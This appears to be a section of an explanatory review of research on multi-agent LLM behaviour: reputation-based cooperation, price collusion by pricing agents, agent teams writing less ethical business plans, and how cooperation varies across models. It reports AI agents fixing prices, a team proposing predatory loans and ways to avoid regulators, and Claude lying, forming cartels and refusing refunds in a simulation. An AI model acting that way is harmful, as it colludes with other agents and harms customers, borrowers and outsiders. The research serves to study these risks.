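In GovSim the same agents meet every month, so they can respond to a neighbour who overfishes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents never had the same partner twice, so they could not respond in this way. One agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received double the amount. The giver could see how generous its partner had been to someone else, so an agent could benefit from a good reputation. After 12 rounds the richer half survived and passed on their strategies to new agents, and this continued for ten generations.

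On average, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups became slightly more generous, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away at least half of what they had on average, while in the two failed runs they gave 44% and 47%. Trust may not develop if initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to locate it.

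It is also unclear whether selection caused the improvement. New Claude agents may have written more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents had survived. Vallinder and Hughes recognised this problem. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a later experiment that adds a neutral condition to separate the two explanations.

Reputation can help strangers who take part in the game, because a player's future partners will see how it treated them, but it does not help anyone outside the game. GovSim has a version in which factories pollute a river, but the only people in it are the factory owners. Vallinder and Hughes warn that society would not want agents to use the same cooperative skills to fix prices.

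### Agents that fix prices

In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, competed to sell products that cost them all the same amount. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. The lysine companies also colluded on prices, but they did so through years of meetings.

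Without the private channel, the agents used a public price list to match each other's prices exactly. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers who compete fiercely also end up with the same price, close to their costs.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) compared the prices set by two GPT-4 agents with exact benchmarks. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could communicate only through those prices. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude. Each product costs 1 to make. Sellers who considered only the current round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. Moving from the lower price to the higher one would earn the two firms about 23 more per round, while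 customers would lose about 39.

The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. They charged the most when told not to undermine profitability, and less when told that a lower price usually sells more units. Agents given the first instructions could also state this fact when asked, so the wording probably changed what they focused on. A business owner could therefore cause higher prices by including a harmless-looking sentence in an agent's instructions.

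Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason, and found that agents that charged more wrote more often about avoiding a price war. They then reran the experiment from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.04 higher on average. This is a small part of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92, but it is good evidence that what agents write about price wars affects prices, which the correlation alone could not show.

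One result fits the theory of repeated games less well. The theory predicts that a seller that cares less about the future will be more tempted to undercut, but telling agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The agents were not told how strongly to prefer earlier profits, so they may have given the instruction little weight.

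In 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the behaviour persisted after two years of progress in AI. The experimental market is much simpler than most real ones, with only two sellers and no customers who can complain or organise.

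*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker version of the effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, while the average price under the second was below it. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions reduced prices but did not eliminate the problem. Subtracting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller reduced them most. These results support changing what agents gain from collusion instead of relying on warnings.

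### Good for the client, bad for everyone else

Agents can harm outsiders without cooperating with a rival. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to teams of agents with different roles. Ten of the twelve jobs came from a simulated consultancy, each based on a real case in which a US agency had penalised a company. The other two were software projects. The researchers scored the results on business value and on ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude to judge the consultancy's proposals.

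In one job, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent recognised that predatory lending was the most profitable option but instead proposed a programme to improve customers' financial health. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Shen and colleagues' summary of the study says the team planned to find customers in low-income areas and sell them 18-month loans that refinance automatically. The plan included ways to minimise attention from regulators.

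Across the 12 jobs, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics difference in the consultancy. People who rated a sample of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

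Dividing the work seems to have been part of the cause. An agent that only had to produce financial projections did not consider how the loans would affect borrowers, whereas an agent working alone had to think about the whole plan. Some team members emailed their concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those members.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between teams and single agents in the consultancy shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05. The teams' business advantage also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06, which suggests that much of it had come from proposals a more careful team would not make. But on a news recommendation project, where false stories attracted more readers, the ethics difference did not change.

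Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference between single agents and teams with the GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics both alone and in teams, so an agent working alone does not necessarily behave well. Still, the study shows that testing one agent is not enough to predict how a team of copies will treat borrowers, patients or readers.

### Do more capable models do better?

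In some of these experiments, stronger models cooperated better. The largest models made GovSim's resources last longest, and Claude models from Opus 4.8 onwards settled their conflicts faster than older ones. But a stronger model can also win a conflict faster, and Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Price-fixing also takes skill. Of the five models that Fish and colleagues first tried, only GPT-4 could reliably find the most profitable price for a single seller.

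*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models were about equally good at games that reward coordination, but in the prisoner's dilemma GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The company that developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

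Newer models were not consistently more cooperative either. Cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but it rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. So a company that upgrades its agent may get a more capable negotiator that treats suppliers quite differently.

The last round of a game is especially informative because a partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. If this behavior carries over to business, a supplier could trust either agent in the middle of a long contract, but would have reason to be more careful with Gemini 3 Pro near the end.

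Longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see only the previous round, but 25% of the time when it could see the last 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both cases. Some capable models consider withholding help even when they lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) classified 39% of o3's private thoughts as reasoning about withholding help or bargaining with it, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

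Training probably explains much of this variation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. The second kind had a reasonable purpose, since an agent that anyone can cheat is of little use to its owner. But it is evidently hard to make agents tougher with dishonest strangers without making them treat honest ones worse.

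### What simulations leave out

Researchers designed most of these tests to produce conflict, so the results do not show how often conflict occurs in ordinary use. In practice, a programmer might see two agents undoing each other's work and stop them within minutes. Customers can switch to another shop, and a company that fixes prices risks prosecution. Simulations without these restraints may overstate how badly agents would behave.

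Experiments that use well-known games can make agents look more cooperative than they are. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many books and articles, and a model may have learned that cooperating is the admirable answer. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which agents' contributions to a shared fund sometimes stayed the same even when the fund returned nothing. Such agents may be following a familiar pattern instead of considering how their choices affect others. If so, they might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation where much more is at stake.

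Outside these simulations, a group of OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 at the expense of an outsider, the AI company Hugging Face. To learn how often agents fight, cooperate or collude in everyday work, researchers would need records from shared code projects, calendars and marketplaces where nobody had arranged a conflict. They would also need to ask people who never hired an agent, such as a patient whose appointment was moved or a customer who paid more, because these people may not appear in the agents' records.
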